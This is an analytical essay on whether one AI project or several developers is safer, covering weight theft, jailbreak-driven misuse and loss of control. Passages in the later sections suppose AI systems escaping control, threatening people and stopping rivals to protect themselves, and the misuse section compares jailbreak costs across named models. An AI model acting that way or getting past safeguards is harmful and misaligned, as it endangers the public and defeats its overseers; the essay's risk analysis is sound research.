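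This need not happen if few employees can reach the weights. RAND notes that most work with a model does not require free access to the full file, so a developer can let people use the model through an interface that is hard to copy from. Knowledge is harder to restrict this way. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how behind better models, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a brief conversation. A small group could do little with them because it could not afford to train a frontier model, but a state could afford to. People who know these techniques would still know them after a merger.

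A single project can present many targets and so have a weakest link, as the F-35 fighter shows. According to the Palisade talk, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property and had every reason to protect it, but Chinese hackers stole many of the designs, partly by going after less secure companies among the many that worked on the plane.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would make the weights harder to steal but also strengthen the motive to steal them, and they do not know which effect is larger. They still lean against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power.

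### One security budget, several targets

Mathematicians have studied part of this problem as the Colonel Blotto game, which goes back to the French mathematician Émile Borel in 1921. Two sides divide limited forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, survey the results, including one for a defender who must hold every target against an attacker who needs only one. If the defender's budget is $X$, the attacker's is $Y$ and there are $n$ targets, the defender's chance of holding them all is

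$$1-\frac{nY}{2X}\ \text{ if } X \ge nY, \qquad \frac{X}{2nY}\ \text{ if } X < nY.$$

A defender with twice the attacker's budget holds a single target with probability 0.75. The probability falls to 0.50 for two targets and 0.25 for four.

These figures follow from what each side does in equilibrium. Both choose their efforts at random, as players do in the weakest-target game, and their budgets limit only their average spending. With one target, the attacker does nothing half the time. When he attacks, he and the defender are equally likely to commit more, so the defender wins three times out of four overall. With two targets, the defender must cover both, while the attacker puts everything into one chosen at random. The two sides are then equally strong at the attacked target, and each wins half the time. With four targets, the defender can match the attacker everywhere only half the time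 and spends nothing otherwise, so the defender wins one time in four.

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, measure the attacker's relative strength as $nY/X$, where $n$ is the number of targets, $Y$ is the attacker's budget and $X$ is the defender's. Doubling the number of targets therefore has the same effect as doubling the attacker's budget. To hold all of four targets with a probability of 0.75, the defender needs eight times the attacker's budget, compared with twice for a single target.

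Whether this is bad news for a world with several developers depends on where the money comes from. If each developer brings its own security budget, $X$ grows along with $n$:

| Number of targets | One budget of $2Y$ for all targets | A budget of $2Y$ for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The shared-budget column fits a company that keeps copies of one model in several data centres. It also fits a government agency with a fixed number of specialists to lend to developers, and possibly the whole industry if good security engineers are scarce. The other column better fits rival companies that each pay for their own protection.

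Even then, pooling would help. If five developers with budgets of $2Y$ merged into one target with a budget of $10Y$, the chance of defending it would be 0.95 instead of 0.75. An attacker would have to spend five times as much to bring the chance back down to 0.75, so in this example merging would reduce security only if it provoked attackers into spending more than that.

The model is a considerable simplification in which whoever commits more to a target always wins there, and protecting one target does nothing for the others. The second assumption is reasonable for guards and inspectors, but an existing security tool can protect a fifth developer for little more than the cost of installing it.

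### Which developer would a thief choose?

The number of developers worth stealing from depends on what the thief wants. Terrorists who want help with a biological weapon could use any model above a certain level of capability, so they would try the developer that is easiest to steal from. This resembles the weakest-target game, except that the theft also harms the victim's rivals. But a government that wants to catch up with the leading developer would gain little from the fourth-best model.

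Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success against the leading developer and a 5% chance against each of four others. If only the leader's weights are worth stealing, the risk of theft is 1% however many other developers there are. If one thief makes a single attempt on one of the other four, the risk is 5%. If a different thief tries each developer, the risk that at least one succeeds is 19%. A single project with a 3% risk would be riskier than the five developers in the first case and safer in the other two.

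A careless developer a year behind the leader adds nothing to the risk of catastrophic misuse while its models are too weak to be dangerous. Once its models become dangerous, it adds its full share of that risk, even if the leader has moved further ahead. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to keep weights from spreading to many actors than to keep them from China, which has both the skill to attack a well-defended project and the strongest motive.

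Recent events suggest that attackers want other models besides the best one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies warned that six Chinese firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which belong to four different developers. This method, distillation, trains one model on another's answers, so it does not require stealing weights. Theft of weights may be more selective. According to the Palisade talk, advanced states can break into almost any target, but doing so takes so many resources that they have to choose their targets.

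If thieves look for the developer that is easiest to steal from, the spread in standards matters more than the average. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic its highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover safety practice in general, so a low grade does not prove that a company guards its weights badly. DeepSeek and Mistral also publish the weights of many of their models, so nobody needs to steal those weights.

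### Where developers stand

RAND proposed five security levels for AI developers after interviewing 32 experts from government, industry and AI companies. Each level describes the protection needed against a more capable class of attacker, and includes protection against all the weaker ones. The Palisade talk and *Security*, a presentation published by the research organisation FAR.AI, put the levels in plain terms:

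| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Opportunists, such as ransomware gangs looking for any easy victim |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Less capable states, and leading states that have higher priorities |
| 5 | The most capable states when the developer is a top priority |

In early 2024, the Palisade director, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most developers were between levels 2 and 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. If both estimates are right, developers have improved a little but could not reliably keep out a state. Both estimates come from outsiders, and *Security* points out that the companies' levels are not public. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the protection of weights among the elements shared by twelve companies'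 policies, but these commitments don't show how secure the weights actually are.

At level 3, having fewer developers would help most against attackers of intermediate ability, such as a weaker state or an unusually able criminal group, who would succeed against some developers and fail against others. Five developers that all really meet the level should be at little risk from ordinary criminals, so reducing their number would prevent few criminal thefts. A leading state might be able to steal from any of the five, and it could probably still steal from a single merged developer at the same level.

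### Known thefts and breaches

According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. The first was Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and the less certain case was a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers and Mistral with early customers, so people outside both companies already held copies.

A 2023 breach at OpenAI exposed information about its models, not the models themselves. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* cites reports that an intruder took details of the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The reports did not suggest that the intruder had reached training data or algorithms. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, who learned of the breach only the following year.

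The most serious recent case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because it could find weaknesses in software. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relates a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published the story. According to EM360Tech, Anthropic had no evidence that the intrusion had gone beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems. Nobody has reported that the group copied the weights.

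Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that each company added to the group made a leak more likely. If each of the 40 had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so was 33%. Five developers with the same 1% risk and no partners would have a combined risk of 4.9%. Mythos had only one developer, so merging developers would not have prevented this incident. (Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but gave no evidence beyond the ease of this break-in.)

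None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a current frontier model's weights from its developer's own systems, but the public record is too short for this to be very reassuring. If five developers each faced an 18% annual risk of theft, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of no thefts in three years. The public record may also omit thefts. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the Palisade director expected that a state had already stolen weights by early 2024. With so little known about $p$, nobody can say with confidence whether a proposed single project would meet the break-even condition.

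### Could a government secure several developers?

Critics of Hadshar and Davidson's analysis argue that several projects would never be nearly as secure as one, because overall security would only be as good as the weakest project's and because more people could leak secrets or spy. Hadshar and Davidson reply that even the weakest project could be well protected. They see no reason in principle why the US government couldn't protect several projects itself or make them meet a high standard, though they add that they are not security experts.

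Five developers that each face a 0.4% annual chance of theft are together about as safe as one that faces a 2% chance, so a government could match the single project's protection against theft by making each of the five about five times as secure. One failure is enough, as the weakest-link argument holds, but a group of five does not necessarily include a developer with poor security.

Companies are unlikely to reach that standard by themselves. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, points out that a company may hold back on security if it thinks its competitors are doing so. The Palisade director guessed that level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid for it alone at a disadvantage. A standard that applied to every company would remove much of that disadvantage, at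 least within one country.

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems of security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and electricity, to design four options for AI. They expect only government-enforced standards to be strong enough against hostile states. These would need a new law and would involve inspections, government teams that test the defences by trying to break in, and the power to suspend a developer's operations. An industry certificate or a condition in federal contracts would be less burdensome, but companies could stay out, and thieves may target those that do.

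The precedents show that a government can impose one standard on many private operators, but not that the standard will keep out a determined state. RAND's earlier report cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, and lists break-ins at US nuclear plants and intelligence agencies. A project run by the government would have the same problem. The Palisade talk notes that Chinese hackers took 22 million records from the US government's personnel files, including what applicants for security clearances had disclosed about their debts and relationships.

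RAND's 2024 report suggests that the research needed for level 5 could take up to five years. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to speed this up, with work on hardware, software, staff and buildings. Any number of developers could use the results, so much of the research cost would not rise with their number. Each developer would still need its own secure buildings, vetted staff and regular inspections. If the government paid for these from a fixed budget, it would be in the position of the defender in the Blotto game, and might protect two developers well but not ten.

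## Misuse when people can choose among many AI systems

Few people who want to misuse an AI model need to steal one. They can open an account with a developer or download an open-weight model, and if one model refuses to help they can try another. Developers that host their own models train them to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block such requests) and look for patterns of misuse afterwards. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests.

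Suppose that people can choose among three systems, and that a single score describes the strength of each one's safeguards:

| System | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A, hosted | 100 | 9 |
| B, hosted | 90 | 4 |
| C, open-weight | 70 | 0 |

An attacker can use any system whose safeguards score lower than his skill, and he picks the most capable of those. If system $i$ has capability $c_i$ and safeguards $g_i$, an attacker of skill $s$ gets

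$$\max\{c_i : g_i < s\}.$$

With a skill of 5, the attacker can't use A but can use B, so he gets 90. Raising A's safeguards from 9 to 10 doesn't change that, but raising B's from 4 to 6 forces him to fall back on C, which gives him 70. A's developer would therefore do more to limit this attacker by helping to strengthen B's safeguards than by strengthening A's.

This is a modified weakest-link rule, in which a system counts only if it is capable enough for the harm in question. If building a weapon requires a capability of 95, only A counts. If it requires 80, B counts too, and an attacker needs only enough skill to get past the weaker of their safeguards. If it requires 60, C also counts, and anyone can get the help they need from it, however good the safeguards on A and B are.

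Adding a system either increases what an attacker can get or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a fourth developer offers a system with a capability of 85 and safeguards of 2. The attacker with a skill of 5 ignores it while he can use B. But once B's developer raises its safeguards to 6, the attacker gets 85 from the new system instead of 70 from C, which removes most of the benefit of B's improvement.

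The rule leaves out at least two things that help attackers. An attacker may split a task, taking the innocent-looking parts to A and the openly harmful ones to C, and so get further than he could with either system alone. Attackers can also use jailbreaks they lack the skill to devise themselves, once an expert posts a working one online.

### How much safeguards differ

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions to find what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks FAR.AI ran. The costs ranged from $58 to more than $14,000.

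Better safeguards on Claude or GPT would therefore make no difference to someone with $300, provided that Grok or Gemini is capable enough for their purpose. The true prices may be lower. The headline figures in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* are for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. But every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against, so developers in B's position could catch up without new research. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard made up of such defences, which is the right kind of remedy if the risk depends on the capable system with the weakest safeguards.

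Government testers have also found large differences. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. But finding one for biological misuse took its experts 40 times as long in one model as in another released only six months earlier. The government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that protection still varies across companies. A fortyfold gain at one company does little to reduce misuse until the other companies with equally capable models match it.

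AI safety rankings should be compared carefully because they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute's grades cover much more than safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with a new one, which checks whether a model's refusals hold up under common jailbreaking techniques. The index also measures whether models answer harmless requests, so a model could score badly for refusing too much. That is useful to a customer, but an overcautious model doesn't help an attacker. The misuse rule depends on how much effort the easiest jailbreak takes for each sufficiently capable system.

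Such comparisons may become harder to make. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports from September that the AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

### Why open weights turn a barrier into a delay

The open-weight model scores zero on safeguards in the example because users can get past them by jailbreaking the model or retraining it slightly, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*. The public's main protection from misuse of an open-weight model is that it is less capable than the best hosted models.

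The AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. Going by the midpoints of these ranges, the gap has shrunk by nearly a third.

Suppose that C trails A by six months in the example, so that both gain five points a month. When B's developer raises its safeguards to 6, the attacker drops from 90 to 70. Four months later, C's successor reaches 90, which restores everything he lost and gives attackers with no skill the same capability. Safeguards on the hosted models still determine who can use a given capability first, but everyone can use it once the lag has passed. If the lag shrank to three months and the frontier moved at the same pace,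 C would already be at 85, and B's stronger safeguards would set the attacker back by only one month.

How much a delay helps depends on the harm. In cybersecurity, attackers who are always six months behind may do limited damage, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws first. Biological weapons are different if any model above a fixed level of capability can guide a small group through making one. Once open-weight models reach that level, the existence of better models makes no difference, except through the defences people built during the delay. Four to seven months is a short time to build them. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed faster than any before them, took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genome to authorisation.

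The institute's figures apply to cyber tasks, and the gap in biology could be wider or narrower. They also measure the time between release dates. A company may finish a model well before releasing it, in which case open-weight models are further behind the company's internal models than its released ones. The delay would become a lasting barrier only if the developers of the best open-weight models stopped publishing models above some level of capability and no other developer took their place.

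### Does one more open model make a difference?

People who defend open release often reply that critics should measure a model's marginal risk, meaning the harm that becomes possible with the model and was not possible without it. A model may explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, but so may a textbook, a search engine or a model that anybody can already download. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in 2024 and found that existing studies mostly failed to measure the marginal risk of open models.

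The example supports the argument. If another company publishes a model with a capability of 65, nobody can do anything new, because C is better and equally free of safeguards. Objecting to that model because it is dangerous in absolute terms would therefore achieve nothing. If the company instead publishes a model with a capability of 75, unskilled attackers gain five points, but attackers who can already use B gain nothing.

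Ho, whose case Farahany summarises in the newsletter *Thinking Freely*, wants governments to gather evidence before they restrict open weights. He warns that some calls for regulation may protect companies that sell closed models rather than the public. He also observes that people who fear bias should want open weights, so that researchers can audit them, while people who fear catastrophe should want closed ones.

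A similar argument applies to whole countries. An article at Just Security contends that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models instead. Both open-weight models in the AI Security Institute's comparison are Chinese, so an American ban would not have removed either. A ban would matter a good deal, however, if an American company were about to publish a much better model.

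Judging releases by marginal risk has three difficulties. The most obvious is that small steps add up. Suppose that building a weapon requires a capability level of 80, and developers publish open models at 72, 74, 76, 78 and 80. Each release looks acceptable to a developer that compares its model only with the latest open one, because it adds just two points, but the fifth makes the weapon possible for everyone.

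The comparison also treats everything now available as permanent. Suppose a company publishes a model with a capability of 90 while B's safeguards are still at 4. The attacker with a skill of 5 can already get 90 from B, so for him the marginal risk is zero. But B's developer could have improved its safeguards the following month and limited him to 70. Once the open model is out, that improvement no longer limits him, because he can use the open model instead. Weak safeguards on a hosted model can be fixed, so they are a poor reason for an open release, which can't be undone.

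Ho's call for evidence has the same problem. Waiting for evidence of harm is sensible if the seller can withdraw the product, but open weights can't be withdrawn, so the evidence may arrive too late to act on. This is a reason to test models before publication, though it doesn't justify a general ban. An article in Tech Policy Press takes roughly this position. It opposes banning open models, foreign or domestic, but also opposes exempting them from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) defends a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. That benefit is real, and a fair test would have to weigh it as well as the risk.

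### A hosted model can go offline and come back

In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of two hosted Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which returned within three weeks. Anthropic had released them on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

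On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 that afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws when the company gave them the same work. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a Chinese family of open-weight models. All eight models that Anthropic tested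 could write the same demonstration.

If that is right, the withdrawal did not stop anyone who wanted those particular results, just as removing A in the example would not stop an attacker who needs a capability of 60. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the government's reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain while comparable capabilities remain available elsewhere. Anthropic also had to change its safeguards, so this explains only part of the outcome. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

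The company now wants the industry to judge jailbreaks partly by marginal risk. In a scoring system it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a jailbreak scores low on "capability gain" if weaker models or other common tools can do what it enables. A standard like this might have kept Fable 5 online. It might also let frontier developers justify weak safeguards by pointing to weak safeguards elsewhere, for the same reason that marginal risk is a doubtful guide to open releases.

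Whatever one thinks of the government's decision, both sides could undo their mistakes. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, switching the models off would have ended access within hours. Because it was less serious, the error left users without the models for 19 days. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, no one could have switched the models off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

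Some people worry about how governments will use this same power to switch models off. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement that followed a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the administration had not published the rules. In October it was unclear which models the rules covered and whether they prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. An analysis from the Center for American Progress likewise describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

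### When the most optimistic party decides

A single developer can decide for everyone by publishing a model's weights. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Several well-meaning parties can each take some step alone, but they disagree about whether it would do good. The step goes ahead if just one of them thinks it would, even when most think it a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

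Suppose a release would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each party estimates this value with a normally distributed random error (standard deviation 1) and releases if its estimate is above zero. A single party would mistakenly release 16% of the time. If the parties' errors are independent, at least one would release 58% of the time with five parties and 82% with ten, even though none of them is reckless or malicious. If the five took a majority vote and kept to it, they would release only 3% of the time.

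Parties that know about the curse can allow for it without talking to each other. If each of the five releases only when its estimate is above 0.83, the chance of a harmful release falls back to 16%. This higher bar would rarely block a good release. If the true value is +1, the chance that at least one of the five clears the bar is still over 98%. The curse is also weaker when the parties rely on the same studies and so make the same errors, because five parties with identical estimates are no more likely to make a harmful release than one.

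Anthropic and OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in 2026. On December 5, they announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Publishing the details would have let other experts check them and shown exactly which systems to replace first, but it would also have given attackers the same information. Neither company published the details, and both told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

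So the curse is not inevitable, but this is a fairly easy case. There were only two parties, and both consulted the same government closely about what to disclose and when. Joint deliberation of this kind is one of the remedies that Bostrom and his co-authors suggest. Both companies also had their own systems to protect, which they plan to move to newer cryptographic standards by mid-2027.

It probably helped that the danger was so clear. In July, Anthropic had published two other attacks, which its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affects any system in use, so little was at stake in publishing them. Few people would have disagreed with that decision, or with the company's decision to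 keep quiet when much more was at stake. The curse does most harm when informed people disagree about whether a release is good, as they do about open weights.

The weaknesses may not stay secret. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that labs outside America are doing this research too. If every organisation that found the weaknesses had an independent 5% chance of publishing them within a year, the chance of publication would be about 10% with two such organisations and 40% with ten. An organisation that wanted to use the weaknesses would keep them secret. Like a lag in open-weight models, the two companies' silence gives defenders time, in this case to replace the vulnerable systems. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but anyone those models refuse can look for another that is capable enough.

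### How many people have access

Some threats depend on how many people can use a model. In 2025 Anthropic ranked widely usable jailbreaks above the theft of weights for one biological threat, because that threat needs many users. This reasoning makes sense if a model might help people with little training build a weapon. Most of them would fail even with the model's help, so the danger comes from the number who try.

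If 1,000 people try and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A criminal group that steals the weights and keeps them to itself might be ten times as likely to succeed as any one of these people, but its chance would still be only 1%. If only a skilled and well-funded team could build the weapon, the 1,000 people would add little risk, and the theft might be the greater danger.

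Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a similar distinction. For known chemical and biological weapons, which people with a basic technical background might make with a model's help, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft. For new kinds of weapon, which would take a well-resourced team, it recommends security at roughly level 4 on RAND's scale. In both cases it also recommends safeguards that are hard to jailbreak.

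When the number of users matters, a partial improvement in safeguards reduces risk more than the example with a single attacker suggests. Suppose that the 1,000 people have skills spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that building the weapon requires a model with a capability of 80. With B's safeguards at 4, 600 people can get the help they need, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 45%. Raising B's safeguards to 6 leaves 400 people and a chance of 33%. Raising them to 9, level with A's, leaves 100 people and a chance of under 10%. An expert with a skill of 9.5 would get past B's safeguards in all three cases. Once an open-weight model reaches 80, all 1,000 people can use it and the chance returns to 63%.

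A jailbreak that takes weeks of expert work is therefore much less dangerous, for this sort of threat, than one that anybody can copy from a website. Anthropic's proposed scoring system accounts for this by rating how much effort a jailbreak takes to use and how easily people can find it. If a jailbreak for a hosted model spreads, the developer can train a new classifier, as Anthropic did in June. But if a thief posts stolen weights online, the number of users can grow just as quickly, and the developer cannot reduce it.

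## Loss of control: whether one unsafe system is enough, or one safe one

Unlike theft and misuse, loss of control does not require someone who wants to do harm, so it can happen to a developer with perfect security and no malicious customers. Whether having more developers makes such a disaster more likely depends on how one developer's failure or success affects everyone else. There are at least four views about this.

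A simple case shows how the risk models differ. Five developers with equal resources are each building a very powerful system. Two of the systems will be safe, meaning they stay under their developers' control, and three will not. The alternative is a single project whose system has a 40% chance of being safe.

| What decides the outcome | Five developers, two with safe systems | Single project, 40% likely to be safe |
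|---|---|---|
| One unsafe system is enough for disaster | Disaster is certain | 60% chance of disaster |
| The first system to become powerful enough decides | 60% chance of disaster, if each is equally likely to be first | 60% chance of disaster |
| One safe system is enough to protect everyone | No disaster | 60% chance of disaster |
| Influence follows resources | People keep about 40% of the influence over the future | 40% chance of keeping all of it, 60% chance of keeping none |

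The top row is Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, the third row is his best-shot rule and the bottom row is his total-effort rule. The case where the first system decides the outcome fits none of these rules, because the fastest developer may be the most careful, the least careful or neither.

### Every system is another draw

Some critics of Hadshar and Davidson's case against a merger compare building a powerful AI system to drawing a ball from an urn. Most balls may be safe, but some are unsafe, and if one unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe, people should draw as few as they can. If each system has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of five is unsafe is 23%.

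The argument assumes that safe systems could not contain an unsafe one. Its supporters point out that humans die easily and cannot be restored from a backup. An AI system might not have to kill many people, since it could get its way by threatening a few powerful ones and their families. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds what it calls the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, such as biology or hacking, and winning there is enough to take over, good defences in every other domain are useless. Defenders would also have to obey the law, while an escaped system could break into servers and hire people with stolen money.

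Each draw from the urn is one system, so a single project that trains five systems draws five times. A merger therefore helps only if it leads to fewer draws or better odds. It could improve the odds if the project studied each system carefully before building the next. Suppose the chance of an unsafe system starts at 5% and halves after every draw. Five draws in a row then carry a total risk of 9.4%, compared with 23% for five simultaneous draws at 5%. Five separate developers could get the same benefit by taking turns and sharing what they learned, although competition would make that hard. If developers train their systems in similar ways, the draws are also less independent than this calculation assumes.

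Solving the technical problem would not remove all the danger. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that every powerful system obeys its owner, and that more and more people own systems able to improve themselves. It argues that one owner will eventually tell a system to hide, improve itself and take over. That would be misuse rather than loss of control, but the risk would grow with the number of owners just as it does with the number of systems.

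The most damaging objection to the urn argument is that AI systems have already escaped their developers' control without causing a catastrophe. The argument's supporters can reasonably reply that they mean much more capable systems, but then a developer adds a draw from the urn only if it builds a system that capable. The best evidence for the argument would be an AI system with modest resources defeating prepared defenders who had far more.

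### The first powerful system decides

Some of the people who first called AI risk a weakest-link problem gave a different reason. They thought the first superintelligent system might improve so quickly that it could stop every project capable of opposing it. If that system was unsafe, no other project would matter. They concluded that the main danger was the country or group least concerned about safety, but this doesn't follow, because a careless developer would decide the outcome only if it built the first such system.

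The difference affects how much each additional developer adds to the risk. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making it safe by then. If the first such system settles the outcome, the risk of disaster is 90% times the chance that somebody builds one. With three developers that chance is $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99.2%, so the risk is 89.3%. The risk is 86.4% with two developers and 72% with one, so the first developer accounts for most of it and the third adds less than three percentage points.

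The two arguments differ more when developers are good at safety. The table repeats the calculation with a 90% chance of making the system safe, and compares it with the urn argument:

| Developers | First system decides, 10% likely to be safe | One unsafe system is enough, 10% likely to be safe | First system decides, 90% likely to be safe | One unsafe system is enough, 90% likely to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
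| 1 | 72% | 72% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 86% | 92% | 9.6% | 15% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 9.9% | 22% |

If the first system determines the outcome, the risk in the fourth column can never exceed 10%, however many developers join, whereas the risk keeps rising towards 100% with each new developer if one unsafe system is enough to cause loss of control.

This calculation treats the developers as equally careful. Suppose instead that a careful developer has a 10% chance of building an unsafe system and a careless one has a 50% chance, that both will finish, and that the careful one is 80% likely to finish first. The risk is then 18%. Slowing the careless developer until the careful one is 95% likely to finish first would reduce the risk to 12%. Under the urn argument, the risk is 55% in both cases, because the careless developer still finishes eventually.

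The first system can determine the outcome only if its lead is large enough to act on. A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who thinks that several American companies are close to fully automating AI research. Hammond expects that improvements that now take three to six months would then arrive at least daily. A company with a three-month lead is now at most about one such improvement ahead of its nearest rival, but at Hammond's pace it would be about ninety ahead.

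Mowshowitz notes that almost nobody outside the leading companies expects such a sudden change in the economy within five years. The most useful thing to watch is whether the leader's systems pull further ahead as AI does more of the research. The lag of open-weight models in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests has been shrinking, which is some evidence against a widening lead. But a shorter lag can still mean a wider gap in capability if progress has sped up enough.

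Even a safe system with a large lead may not stop unsafe ones. An unsafe system might stop its rivals to protect itself, but a safe one would act only as its owner wished, and the law generally doesn't allow a company to shut down a competitor's project. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI system working for the police could intervene only after a crime and only within its own territory. A government might let its own systems go further, but that would require political support.

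If the leader doesn't stop the others, each later project is another draw from the urn. Suppose five developers finish one after another, and each has a 10% chance of building an unsafe system. If the first safe system always stops the remaining projects, the total risk is 10%. If safe systems never stop them, it is about 41%. If each safe system has a 50% chance of stopping the rest, it is about 18%. The urn and first-system arguments therefore describe the two extremes, and where the risk falls between them depends on what a safe leader would be willing and allowed to do.

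### One careful developer protects the rest

Defenders of having several projects suggest that one responsible developer could prevent disaster even if another is unsafe. It might find a way to make powerful systems safe, provide convincing evidence of a danger, or use its own safe systems to defend everyone. Each additional developer then adds another chance of success. If each of five developers has an independent 40% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 92%.

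Whether competitors would adopt a safe method depends partly on commercial interests, since sharing it could give away valuable knowledge. Evidence of danger is easier to share. The defenders argue that if an experiment clearly showed ordinary training producing systems that scheme for power, every project would do more to prevent it, and regulators would also pay attention. They think such an experiment would be less likely if only one of the five leading companies, chosen at random, still existed.

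If the government responded by stopping other companies from building larger models, critics would call that centralisation too. This disagreement is partly about definitions. Hadshar and Davidson count AI development as centralised only when a single project trains the models, so five companies under a strict regulator would not qualify. The more substantive disagreement is about whether companies would change course. One critic guessed that a shared method for making AI safe at any scale would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for convincing evidence of danger and 20% for a set of practical safety standards.

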